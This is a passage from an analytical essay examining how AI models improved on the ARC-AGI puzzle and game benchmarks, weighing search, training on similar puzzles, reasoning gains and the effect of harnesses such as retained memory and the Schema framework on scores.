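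The loop also depends heavily on the model inside it. The feedback shows which cells are wrong, but the model has to come up with a better rule. ARC Prize notes that a loop works only if the model already has enough knowledge of the subject. When Poetiq replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2, its cost per task dropped from $31 to under $8, and the company thought a higher reasoning setting was probably cheaper than a lower one because the model reached correct answers sooner. Poetiq also adjusted its prompt and code, so the new model may not account for all of the improvement. But if the loop's searching produced most of the gains, one would expect a big rise in score to require more cycles and more money.

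Later models also relied less on outside loops. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on the semi-private tasks without one, matching Poetiq's result using Gemini 3 Pro with one. ARC Prize had expected companies to build such refinements into their own systems, and a long chain of reasoning can already contain many rounds of proposing and checking. A higher score without an outside loop may therefore mean that the model needs less search, or that it now searches internally, where no one outside the company can count the steps.

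### Training on similar puzzles

OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks before its well-known result on the first ARC benchmark. Competition entrants have gone much further by building systems only for ARC, and many write programs that generate new training puzzles, or synthetic data.

NVARC, the 2025 winner, is a good example. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA started from the ARChitects' 2024 system and made heavy use of synthetic puzzles. NVIDIA describes the entry as a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. The ARChitects' system scored 2.5% on the semi-private tasks, and NVARC scored 24.03% on the private ones.

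Synthetic data can't explain all of the gains, because NVARC also used test-time training, in which a model's weights change while it is solving a puzzle. The system briefly trains the model on the new puzzle's examples before generating an answer, so the model literally adapts to each puzzle. A commercial reasoning model's weights stay fixed, so it has to store anything it learns about a puzzle in its written working. But the ARChitects' 2024 system also used test-time training and scored only 2.5%, so test-time training alone wasn't enough.

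For commercial models, the best-known evidence of such training comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. When ARC Prize tested it, the model's working described the target as "Green (3)" and the pattern as "Magenta (6)". ARC puzzles are usually displayed with those colours for those numbers, but ARC Prize's prompt gave the puzzle only as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model must have recognised the format and used the colour code it had learned in training.

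This shows that Gemini had seen ARC material, which is unsurprising because the public tasks have been online since 2019 and researchers have written a lot about them. It doesn't show that Google trained Gemini specially for the test or that Gemini had seen any secret tasks. ARC Prize says it can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it helped.

In the symbol test by Beger and colleagues, GPT-5.2 kept about two-thirds of its score on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks when punctuation marks replaced the usual digits, so familiarity with the notation was probably worth a third of the score at most. But the test can't measure familiarity with the kinds of rule that ARC's designers like, because that familiarity would still help after the symbols changed.

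### Overfitting on knowledge

Overfitting usually means that a model has memorised its training examples instead of learning the general pattern, so it does badly on anything new. Secret test tasks expose this kind of overfitting. Chollet and colleagues think reasoning models have made possible another kind that secret tasks don't expose, which they call knowledge-dependent overfitting.

Suppose a solver can handle any puzzle that is one new idea away from a puzzle it knows. If it knows only 50 puzzles, it will fail most of the secret ones. Its developers then train it on 100,000 varied puzzles of the same general kind. Nearly every secret puzzle is now one idea away from something it knows, and its score approaches 100%. It hasn't memorised any answers, and it does adapt to each new puzzle, but it still fails on anything that needs two new ideas at once. By Chollet's formula, the developers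 have reduced the generalisation difficulty of the test without making the solver more intelligent.

This can happen only if the secret tasks resemble the public ones. ARC-AGI-2's designers matched the sets, at least in difficulty, so that a score on one would predict a score on the others. That makes the benchmark more reliable, but it also makes practice on the public tasks more useful. Mithil Vakde, an engineer who builds small ARC solvers, thinks the resemblance goes beyond difficulty, and says in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed for the first benchmark's evaluation puzzles also appears in its training puzzles.

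Chollet and colleagues think overfitting explains only part of the gains. They say reasoning models have shown "non-zero fluid intelligence" and can adapt to tasks slightly different from what they know, but reason well only about subjects their training has covered. They add that people aren't limited in this way. That seems too strong, because people also reason better about things they know well, though ARC Prize's testers solved two-thirds of the test grids after only a tutorial.

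The spring 2025 scores are a partial test of the theory. By then, ARC-AGI-1 had been public for more than five years, and ARC-AGI-2 used the same format and drew on the same core knowledge. If familiarity with ARC were enough, o3 and the ARChitects' system should have scored much higher than 3%. Defenders of the theory can plausibly reply that ARC-AGI-2's combined rules were too far from anything the models had seen, and that scores rose once developers had the new public tasks to train on. But this reply makes the theory hard to refute, because defenders can then explain any score, high or low, by how well the training data covered the tasks.

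### Is such training cheating?

Using the public tasks for training breaks no rule, since ARC Prize publishes its training set partly for that purpose. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* cut entries off from the internet during the test and require winners to publish their code, but the 2025 winners openly used synthetic puzzles. People have also arguably had far more preparation than any machine. An adult attempting a grid puzzle has spent decades looking at objects, sorting them and noticing patterns, while a model that starts with rows of digits has to get that preparation some other way.

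The case against is that the benchmark is supposed to be impossible to prepare for. Chollet and colleagues say this about the first set, and it is why a score can stand in for skill-acquisition efficiency. People's preparation is general, since they don't acquire a sense of objects in order to do well on ARC. The human tests offer some support for this view. If practice with puzzles were what mattered, participants who rated themselves good at puzzles should have done clearly better, and they didn't. A system that needs large numbers of made-up ARC puzzles to reach the same score seems to be relying on something else.

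How serious this objection is depends on what the score is used to show. A company that only wants to know whether a model can find rules in small grids doesn't need to care how the model learned to do it. But as evidence of general intelligence, the score becomes less informative the more the model has practiced on ARC, even if everyone followed the rules. Calling the practice cheating would require evidence that a developer had hidden it or obtained the secret answers, and ARC Prize doesn't claim either.

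### What small networks can do

Several small networks that have never read any text have done surprisingly well on these puzzles, which suggests that scores don't depend on broad knowledge of the world.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters. It starts each puzzle with random weights, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, and gives one answer. It depends on the idea that the best explanation of data is the one that allows the shortest complete description. Listing a 10-by-10 grid cell by cell takes about 332 bits, because each cell can have any of ten colours. A rule that produces the output from the input may take far fewer, and it will also predict the missing grid. Training therefore penalises the network for errors in reproducing the grids and for the amount of information it uses. It makes small adjustments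 to one set of weights until the description stops getting shorter, without branching into several candidates.

CompressARC scored 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. Neither the search explanation nor the training explanation fits this result well, because CompressARC doesn't compare rival rules or learn from other puzzles. But its designers built some knowledge into the network, such as by making it treat certain transformed versions of a puzzle as equivalent.

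Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. It starts with a guess at the answer and a set of internal numbers that serve as a scratchpad. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the scratchpad several times, using the puzzle and its current guess, and then updates the guess. This refinement loop runs inside the network, without using language or programs. Vakde scored 44% on the same benchmark by training a small network from scratch on the public training puzzles and on the examples of the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half and cost 67 cents.

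These results weaken the case for treating a score of 40% on ARC-AGI-1 as a sign of general intelligence, since networks that can do nothing else reached it with about a thousand puzzles or fewer. They did poorly on ARC-AGI-2, where CompressARC scored 4%, Vakde's network 7% and the Tiny Recursive Model 8%. At the beginning of 2026, one could still reasonably have argued that ARC-AGI-2 required the knowledge or reasoning of a large model.

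A network entered in the 2026 competition makes that harder to maintain. Its developers trained it from scratch with 76 million parameters, and according to Faisal it scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, whose tasks they couldn't see. It is about a fiftieth the size of NVARC's model but scored higher, and it also beat the score Gemini 3 Pro achieved without a loop a year earlier. Case and Danger's AlexNot, which has no neural network, had already shown that a narrow system could solve some of the published tasks.

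On balance, the small networks give limited support to the training explanation. Specialised practice, with some adjustment to each new puzzle, is enough for them to solve about a third of ARC-AGI-2, so a general-purpose model that scores in the thirties has done nothing a narrow specialist couldn't match. The support is limited because a specialist's success isn't evidence of how a general model gets its answers, and because none of these networks scores close to 90%.

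### The case for better reasoning

The first argument that the models have become better at reasoning is their performance on the private tasks. Chen's system ran without an internet connection on puzzles that ARC Prize had kept for the final ranking, so it can't have looked up or memorised the answers. Leaked information is also an unlikely explanation, because the scores entrants saw during the competition came from the other secret set. The system scored 91.25%, producing the right grid for the great majority of puzzles whose rules it had not seen before. But knowledge-dependent overfitting would also lead to success on secret tasks, so this result is evidence against memorisation but not against heavy preparation.

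Cost is more useful for judging the search explanation. The 2025 winner spent about 20 cents per task, and the 2026 winner could have spent at most 42 cents. Spending therefore no more than about doubled, which can't by itself explain why the score nearly quadrupled. Human testers cost more than either winner, with ARC Prize paying them between $10 and $15 for each test grid they solved.

But a dollar buys more computing each year, so a system may search more than before at the same price. Entrants have also become very good at fitting large models onto small machines. Frieder, for example, compressed an open model with 176 billion parameters, 44 times as many as NVARC's, to fit the competition's hardware. So some of the progress in the competition came from AI companies outside it, which released stronger general models that entrants could adapt.

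The number of tokens a model writes would measure search better than price does. Chollet and colleagues give one case from the first benchmark, in which Gemini 3 Pro solved a puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same one. A model can do very little trial and error in 96 tokens. Gemini 3 Pro either saw the rule almost immediately or already knew the puzzle, and we can't tell which from a single case. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes both new models as getting better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. We would expect that from better reasoning, but it is a company's general description of its products, not a measurement on these puzzles.

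In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues predicted that closing the accuracy gap would mainly take engineering, whereas closing the efficiency gap would take fundamental science and new ideas. By the end of that year, four teams had scored above 85% within the competition's compute limit. If efficiency is measured by compute, either the new ideas came quickly or engineering was enough. If it is measured by how much a system has to learn beforehand, as in Chollet's original definition, the gap may not have narrowed, because a large model trained on much of the internet has learned from far more experience than a person given a short tutorial.

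Search alone is the weakest of the explanations. Blind search hardly works on ARC-AGI-2, and although refinement loops added 23 points in late 2025, commercial models soon matched that score without an outside loop. Better reasoning and better preparation are much harder to tell apart, since both would produce high scores on secret tasks at low cost. The cleanest experiment would compare two copies of a large model, one of them trained without any ARC puzzles or anything like them. That would be expensive, and only a company with a leading model could do it. ARC Prize instead changed the test in March 2026, replacing the static grids with games that don't come with examples of right answers.

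## Can models adapt to games whose rules and goals they are not told?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games with no instructions or worked examples to check ideas against. The player has to press keys to find out what they do, and every press counts against its score. Pfister and Jud complain that in most real problems, such as getting coffee from an unfamiliar machine, nobody can try every combination first, and these games reflect that limit better.

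### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action per turn. Depending on the game, that action can be pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. The game waits for the player to act, so fast reflexes don't help. Each game is a series of levels, and nobody tells the player what it takes to finish one.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. A game might show a red block, a blue outline of the same shape and a grey wall between them. The player explores by pressing keys to see what happens. After a few presses, the player has a model of the controls, in which four keys move the block and the wall stops it. The matching outline suggests a goal, which is to fit the block inside it. The player then plans a route around the wall. The static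 puzzles tested mainly modelling, because they supplied the evidence and the goal was always to produce an output grid.

Like the puzzles, the games assume only core knowledge. The designers avoided numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go", and they named each game with a four-character code, such as ls20, that reveals nothing about the game. Each game's first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, which would mean the games were probably too alike.

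ARC Prize also tried to prevent models from winning by luck. Tufa Labs had won a preview competition in the summer of 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games, using a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the top two entries as exploring as many actions as possible in the hope of hitting on a winning combination by chance. For the full benchmark, ARC Prize ran random players on the games for up to a million moves. Its standard was that random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though it allows a higher rate on tutorial levels, and the chance on the first level of ls20 is 1 in 355.

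ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 back, split equally between a semi-private set for commercial models and a fully private set for its competition. It made the hidden games different from the public ones to limit the value of practice, and also made them harder. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games but 7.78% on the semi-private ones.

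### Moves count, but thinking doesn't

For scoring, an action is anything the player does that changes the state of the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count as actions.

Suppose a level has five working keys and takes ten presses in the right order. There are about 9.8 million possible sequences, too many to try in the game. But a player who has pressed each key once or twice and knows what it does can work through sequences in its head or in written reasoning, then carry out the best one. The sequences it considers but doesn't play don't count against its score.

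This kind of simulation can't replace exploration, because it requires knowing the rules, which the player can learn only by making moves. If the player has misunderstood what a key does, it will find a plan that works in the simulation but not in the game. It can, however, test a new theory of the rules against its past moves without making more. Those moves then serve the same purpose as the example grids in a static puzzle, except that the player had to choose them and use up turns making them.

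ARC Prize gives the models no tools in its official tests, though a company's service may use its own tools without disclosing it. *ARC-AGI-3* uses the number of moves as a single proxy for data, time, computation and risk. This is a reasonable proxy for data and risk, since the player learns something from every move and may lose a life, but a very poor one for computation. Chollet's 2019 formula also fails to account for computation.

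### The scoring formula

ARC Prize calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. In the April 2026 version of the paper, the score for one level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ is the human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize had ten people try each game. It ranks those who completed the level by how many actions they used and takes the person in the middle, or the slower of the middle two.

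Here is how the formula works for a level with a baseline of 20 actions:

| Actions the model took | Ratio $h/a$ | Score for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Not finished after 100 | — | 0% |

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline, and the last row reflects this limit. The cap of 1.15 prevents a model from earning a huge score by finding a two-move exploit. The paper's text gives 115% as the maximum for a level, but the printed formula squares the cap and so allows about 132%.

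Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 15. A model that completes only the first three levels, using the same number of moves as the baseline, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, for the game. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so playing the early levels well can't make up for failing to finish the later ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

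Very different performances can therefore produce the same score. A model scores 64% if it finishes every level using 25% more moves than the baseline, or if it matches the baseline in 64% of the games and completes no levels in the rest.

### What a score of 100% means for people

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning, as with ARC-AGI-2, that at least two people solved each one. 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the typical successful attempt took about eight minutes.

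When ARC Prize announced the benchmark, it compared this 100% with AI scores below 1%. momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls that comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get a striking result. The two figures do measure different things, since the 100% is the share of games that somebody solved and the AI figure is an efficiency score. An ordinary person would not score 100% by the efficiency formula, because some people never finish a level and about half of those who do use more moves than the baseline. momom2 estimates that the average person would score roughly 40% to 80%, based on values read off the paper's graphs with an AI model's help.

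momom2 also objects to squaring the ratio, which punishes slow play heavily. But the squaring can't explain the models' low scores at launch. Because ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, the ratio is at least 0.2 on any completed level, and squaring it can cut the score by a factor of five at most. Without the squaring, the best launch score of 0.50% would have been no higher than 2.5%. Even momom2's lowest estimate for people is 16 times that. The criticism matters more for later models, whose scores fall within the estimated human range.

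### From under 1% to around 80%

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's minimal standard harness tells the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, shows it the screen, and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The table shows scores on the semi-private games with this harness.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
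|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| March | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By 1 May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| By 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Between May and July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% |
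| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

Sources give different scores for Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives 79%, and a figure of 81.2% is also in circulation. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72%, but that appears to be the best score with any harness, since the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. On either standard figure, Fable 5.2 was more than eight points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

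The early and late scores aren't perfectly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new standard prompt with explicit wording encouraging the model to carry notes forward. ARC Prize didn't retest the six models it had already run, which would have cost about $40,000, so some of the improvement between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 may come from the prompt. The much larger gains from 1.5% to 62.7% and beyond came after the change, so the new prompt can't explain them.

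Models that did well on the static puzzles did not always do well on the games. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on the games. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower on the puzzles, at 90.4%, but nearly four times as high on the games, so the puzzle scores did not reflect whatever had improved between the two. In October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and still only 5.81% on the games.

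ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes the jump to strong logical reasoning and notes that the model completed five public games no earlier model had beaten. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model translated tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before.

### How the early models went wrong

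Game records show each move next to the reasoning behind it, which helps locate a player's mistakes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs on the public games, from when both models were still scoring below 1%. ARC Prize's staff wrote the correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common errors.

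Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 had found that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key pour or dip paint. It never combined these facts into a plan, and scored 0%. In cn04, it found that it should rotate a shape and then place it, but it aimed for the wrong kind of overlap and followed a sign of progress that didn't exist.

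The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Sokoban and Pong. The game ls20 involves key combinations, but GPT-5.5 suggested that it might be Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its reasoning: "The central object might be the ball." The model then spent its moves testing a theory unrelated to the game. This is close to what Chollet called "memorize, fetch, apply", because the model used a stored pattern instead of forming a new one.

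The third error was to finish a level without learning how the game worked. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The game is about matching shapes and pushing, but the first level happened to be easy enough to complete with the wrong theory. On the second level, the model concluded that it should click on each target to fill it, and it never recovered. This resembles the unintended rules that Beger and colleagues found in the grid puzzles, where a shortcut can earn full marks. A game with several levels exposes such shortcuts better because the next level requires the real rule.

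Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and kept it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 proposed more possibilities, often including the right one, but didn't commit to it. In the game ar25, it identified that movements were mirrored, then went on to propose Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. More candidate ideas won't help a model that fails in this way, because it already has the right idea but fails to distinguish it from the others, as when a correct grid loses a vote.

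ARC Prize's analysis doesn't report how often each error occurred. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in its official runs, so its examples come from a separate set-up that prompted it to explain itself. The analysis also has no matching record of what people were thinking. The Decoder says that a person who knows Breakout would almost never make GPT-5.5's mistake, but people also approach new games by comparing them with old ones, and ARC Prize accepted games that as many as eight out of ten people failed to finish. People may be better at dropping the comparison when it stops working.

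### Fewer moves and a lower bill

GPT-6 Astra came out four months after that analysis. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels.

The 96% figure can't cover every level of the run that scored 62.7%. A model that beat the baseline on 96% of all levels would lose credit only on the other 4%, and it would score above 90% even if those were all final levels, which carry the most weight. The figure probably either comes from runs with a harness that preserves the model's earlier reasoning, where Astra scored over 98%, or leaves out the levels Astra didn't finish. In that second case, it shows only that Astra was efficient when it succeeded, which is a weaker result.

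People also had little reason to save moves. ARC Prize paid them $5 for each game they solved, however many actions they took, and prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes. It made sense for them to press a few keys to see what happened instead of stopping to think. The early prompt for the models didn't mention saving moves either, but a model can deliberate for thousands of tokens before each move without lowering its score. A person with eight other games to play probably won't think that long.

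ARC Prize also tested Astra at different levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before acting. On the standard harness, more effort raised the score and lowered the cost:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Total cost | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | $874 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | $740 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | $678 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | $475 |

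The last column shows the total cost divided by the 55 semi-private games. Each move requires a new request containing the screen and the model's notes, so the total cost is roughly the number of moves multiplied by the cost per move. If extra thought doubles the cost per move but cuts the number of moves to a quarter, the total cost halves. A model that thinks too little also wastes money by continuing to make poor moves until it reaches the limit on a level.

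Astra's best score came from its cheapest run, whereas the o3 preview scored 12 points higher on the first benchmark when it used about 170 times as much computing. Astra's result is hard to explain if the model succeeds through sheer computing power, at least when one compares the same model at different settings. Even Astra's cheapest run cost more than 20 times as much per game as ARC Prize's human testers, who played about nine games per session, which works out at between $13 and $21 per game.

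### What is left of the brute-force charge

Blind trial and error in the games can't produce results like Astra's. Random play almost never finishes a level after the tutorial, and a model that takes several times as many moves as a person gets little credit even if it finishes. Any search Astra does must therefore happen mostly in its reasoning, where ARC Prize doesn't count it.

Pfister and Jud would presumably object that a search inside the model is still a search. But they also regard working out how to represent a problem as the hard part, and in these games the model must do that itself. Before it can try out a million plans in its reasoning, it has to work out the objects, the controls and the goal from a small number of moves. ARC Prize observed that Astra did this partly by writing the rules down in a compact notation of its own.

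It would be more informative to count the moves a player needs to discover the rules separately from those it needs to carry out a plan. *ARC-AGI-3* does something similar for people by comparing the best first attempt with an estimate of the fewest moves needed by someone who already understands the game. It attributes the difference to learning. If Astra saves most of its moves relative to people while learning the rules, it is drawing better conclusions from less evidence than they do, but if it saves them afterwards, it may only be planning more carefully, which a large hidden search could explain.

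The move count also can't show how much a model learned about such games in training. ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to reflect systems that nobody has specially prepared, but it can't inspect a company's training data. A model that had practised on thousands of made-up games with blocks, outlines and walls would need very few moves to guess what an outline is for, and its score would look the same as that of a model that had worked it out without that practice.

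## When software around the model raises its score, which of them has adapted?

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that changed what it could remember between moves. The model, the games and the scoring formula were the same. The lower score could be read as measuring a model deprived of its memory, or the higher score as measuring a framework that people had designed. The right reading depends on the harness, since some only lengthen a model's memory while others give it a detailed procedure for working out an unfamiliar game.

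### What a model keeps between moves

Each move requires a new request to the model, which receives the screen, reasons privately and replies with an action. The standard harness then discards the private reasoning and carries forward only the reply. If a model uses 5,000 tokens to work out that one key turns a bucket, but replies with only its next key press, it has to work out what that key does again on the following move.

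Some early models played without keeping notes. ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models, unlike others, replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1", so it reworded the standard prompt to say that context would carry forward. But missing notes can't be the main reason for the scores below 1% at launch, because Claude Opus 4.6 didn't reply this way and still scored only 0.50%.

The second harness, called the provider adapter, uses memory features designed by the company that makes the model. It keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the conversation gets too long, it compacts the history, replacing older material with a shorter version. Faisal reports the same pair of tests for two later models, which gives three pairs of scores:

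| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini by more than 20 points on the standard harness and by 2.5 points with the adapter. Much of the larger gap therefore came from how well each model could play from its own notes, though the scores with the adapter were so close to 100% that they left little room for other differences to show.

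The adapter also made reasoning effort almost irrelevant. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did much better when it thought longer before each move. With the adapter, it did about equally well at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Total cost with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $18,147 |
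| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Much of the extra test-time compute in the standard results therefore probably went into rederiving what the model had already discovered, which is unnecessary if the model retains its discoveries. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. That is odd if retained reasoning explains the gain, since there should be little reasoning to retain at that setting. Perhaps the compacted history matters more, or Astra reasons in the visible part of its replies.

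### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment from July, before Astra came out. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had finished commercial video games and solved open problems in mathematics. The company's researchers read the model's attempts and saw that it spent a long time on each move but made little progress.

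They blamed two features of the official harness. It threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, each taking at least one character, so the conversation could hold at most 42 screens. A model on its hundredth move could no longer see what it had learned on the first level unless it had copied it into later notes.

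OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction switched on, both ordinary settings in its own products. It kept the context limit about the same.

| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Official harness | Two settings on |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Output tokens | — | about one-sixth as many |

In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol now finished all six levels. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% by the same formula, so Sol was still worse than an average person. OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting, so we can't tell which helped more.

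Sol tripled its score while cutting its output tokens by five-sixths, so most of the output it cut had not been useful search. This is some evidence against the view that these models succeed by searching harder.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored. Those figures come from different games, and Sol's official score was 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones, so the experiment doesn't show that Sol was the better player. But it casts doubt on the official comparison, in which Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as Sol. The Decoder says the dispute is over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. If so, part of Opus 5's lead came from better memory.

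### Is memory part of the player?

One argument for counting the higher scores is that the people who set the human baseline remembered their earlier moves and what they had concluded from them. A person who forgot their conclusions after every key press, and had only a few scribbled notes, would do badly at these games however well they reasoned. Psychologists would say that the standard harness measured that person's performance but badly understated their competence. OpenAI adds that it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so discarding it tests them under conditions they weren't trained for.

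But deciding what to write down is also part of learning. A player who has understood a game should be able to state the rules in a few lines, and the standard harness lets a model do that. Claude Fable 5.2 scored around 80% under it, so the restriction doesn't make the games impossible. A low score on the standard harness may therefore reflect an inability to tell which discoveries will matter later, which is a real weakness but a narrower one than being unable to adapt to a new game.

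Constantin draws the stronger conclusion in the title, that Astra's score came from the harness and not the model. Constantin's evidence is that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and no adapter. This shows that memory raises Astra's score more than extra reasoning does, but not that the adapter solved the games. The adapter contains no rules, strategies or descriptions of objects, and Astra had to work out anything about a particular game before the adapter could carry it forward.

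Comparing models supports this. With similar memory settings, Sol reached only 38.3%, and that was on the games it found easier. Constantin also notes that many news reports, including one from the same outlet, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With both models on the standard harness, switching from Sol to Astra added 55 points. Giving Astra the adapter then added another 37.

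ARC Prize now uses the two harnesses to answer different questions, and under its testing policy it reports their results separately and labels each one. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so it is better for comparing companies. According to The Decoder, Chollet responded to OpenAI's results by saying that general settings are fair if the company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to every customer. He accepted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this was tolerable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

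He ruled out harnesses that people build to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. The policy's reason is that no test-taker, human or machine, should have extra "information, context, strategy, or answers". Remembering its own moves gives a model nothing that people lack, but a written method for solving this kind of game is a strategy. Teams can post results from their own harnesses on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, but even those entries must be general purpose.

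### Schema, a procedure for playing like a physicist

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues released in July 2026, goes well beyond memory. It has the model treat each game as a physicist treats nature, by writing down a law, checking it against observations and using it to predict. In a simple game with a red block, a blue outline and a grey wall, it would work roughly like this:

1. The model decides what the screen contains. It treats the red cells as one block with a position, the blue cells as a target and the grey cells as an obstacle. Zeng and colleagues call this state grounding.
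2. The model writes the game's mechanism as a program that takes a screen and an action and returns the next screen. Its first version moves the block one cell in the direction of the key.
3. A testing tool runs the program on every move played so far. On the seventh move, the program pushes the block into the wall, but the recorded screen shows that the block stayed where it was. The model adds a rule about walls and tests again.
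4. When the program reproduces the whole record, ordinary software searches inside it for a route to the target.
5. The harness plays the route in the real game. If a screen differs from the prediction, the model revises its program.

This resembles the refinement loops that raised scores on the static puzzles, except that the model has to collect its own examples by playing. The fourth step is literal search, and it takes little compute. Four keys allow about a trillion sequences of 20 moves, but a single block on this screen can be in at most 4,096 places, and the software needs to consider each place only once. Breadth-first search checks every position one move away, then every new position two moves away, and so on until it reaches the target. It always finds the shortest route if the program describes the game correctly.

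With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 98.98% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35%, up from 13.3% with the official harness.

Those scores include some replayed games. Opus 4.8 played every game first, and Fable 5, a stronger model, replayed any game on which it scored below 80. Schema kept the better result. For the other score, Sol played first at extra-high effort and replayed its weak games at maximum. A rule like this raises the average even if the player doesn't improve. Suppose a player scores 100 on a game half the time and 40 the other half, for an average of 70. If it replays each game where it scored 40 and keeps the better result, its average rises to 85. ARC Prize's official tests use a single run.

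*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang et al., 2026) recalculated the scores of several harnesses under common rules. Counting only the first 500 moves of each game lowered Schema's score with the two Claude models to 84.4%. Some of its retained runs had lasted up to 3,000 moves, and together those runs cost $6,447.

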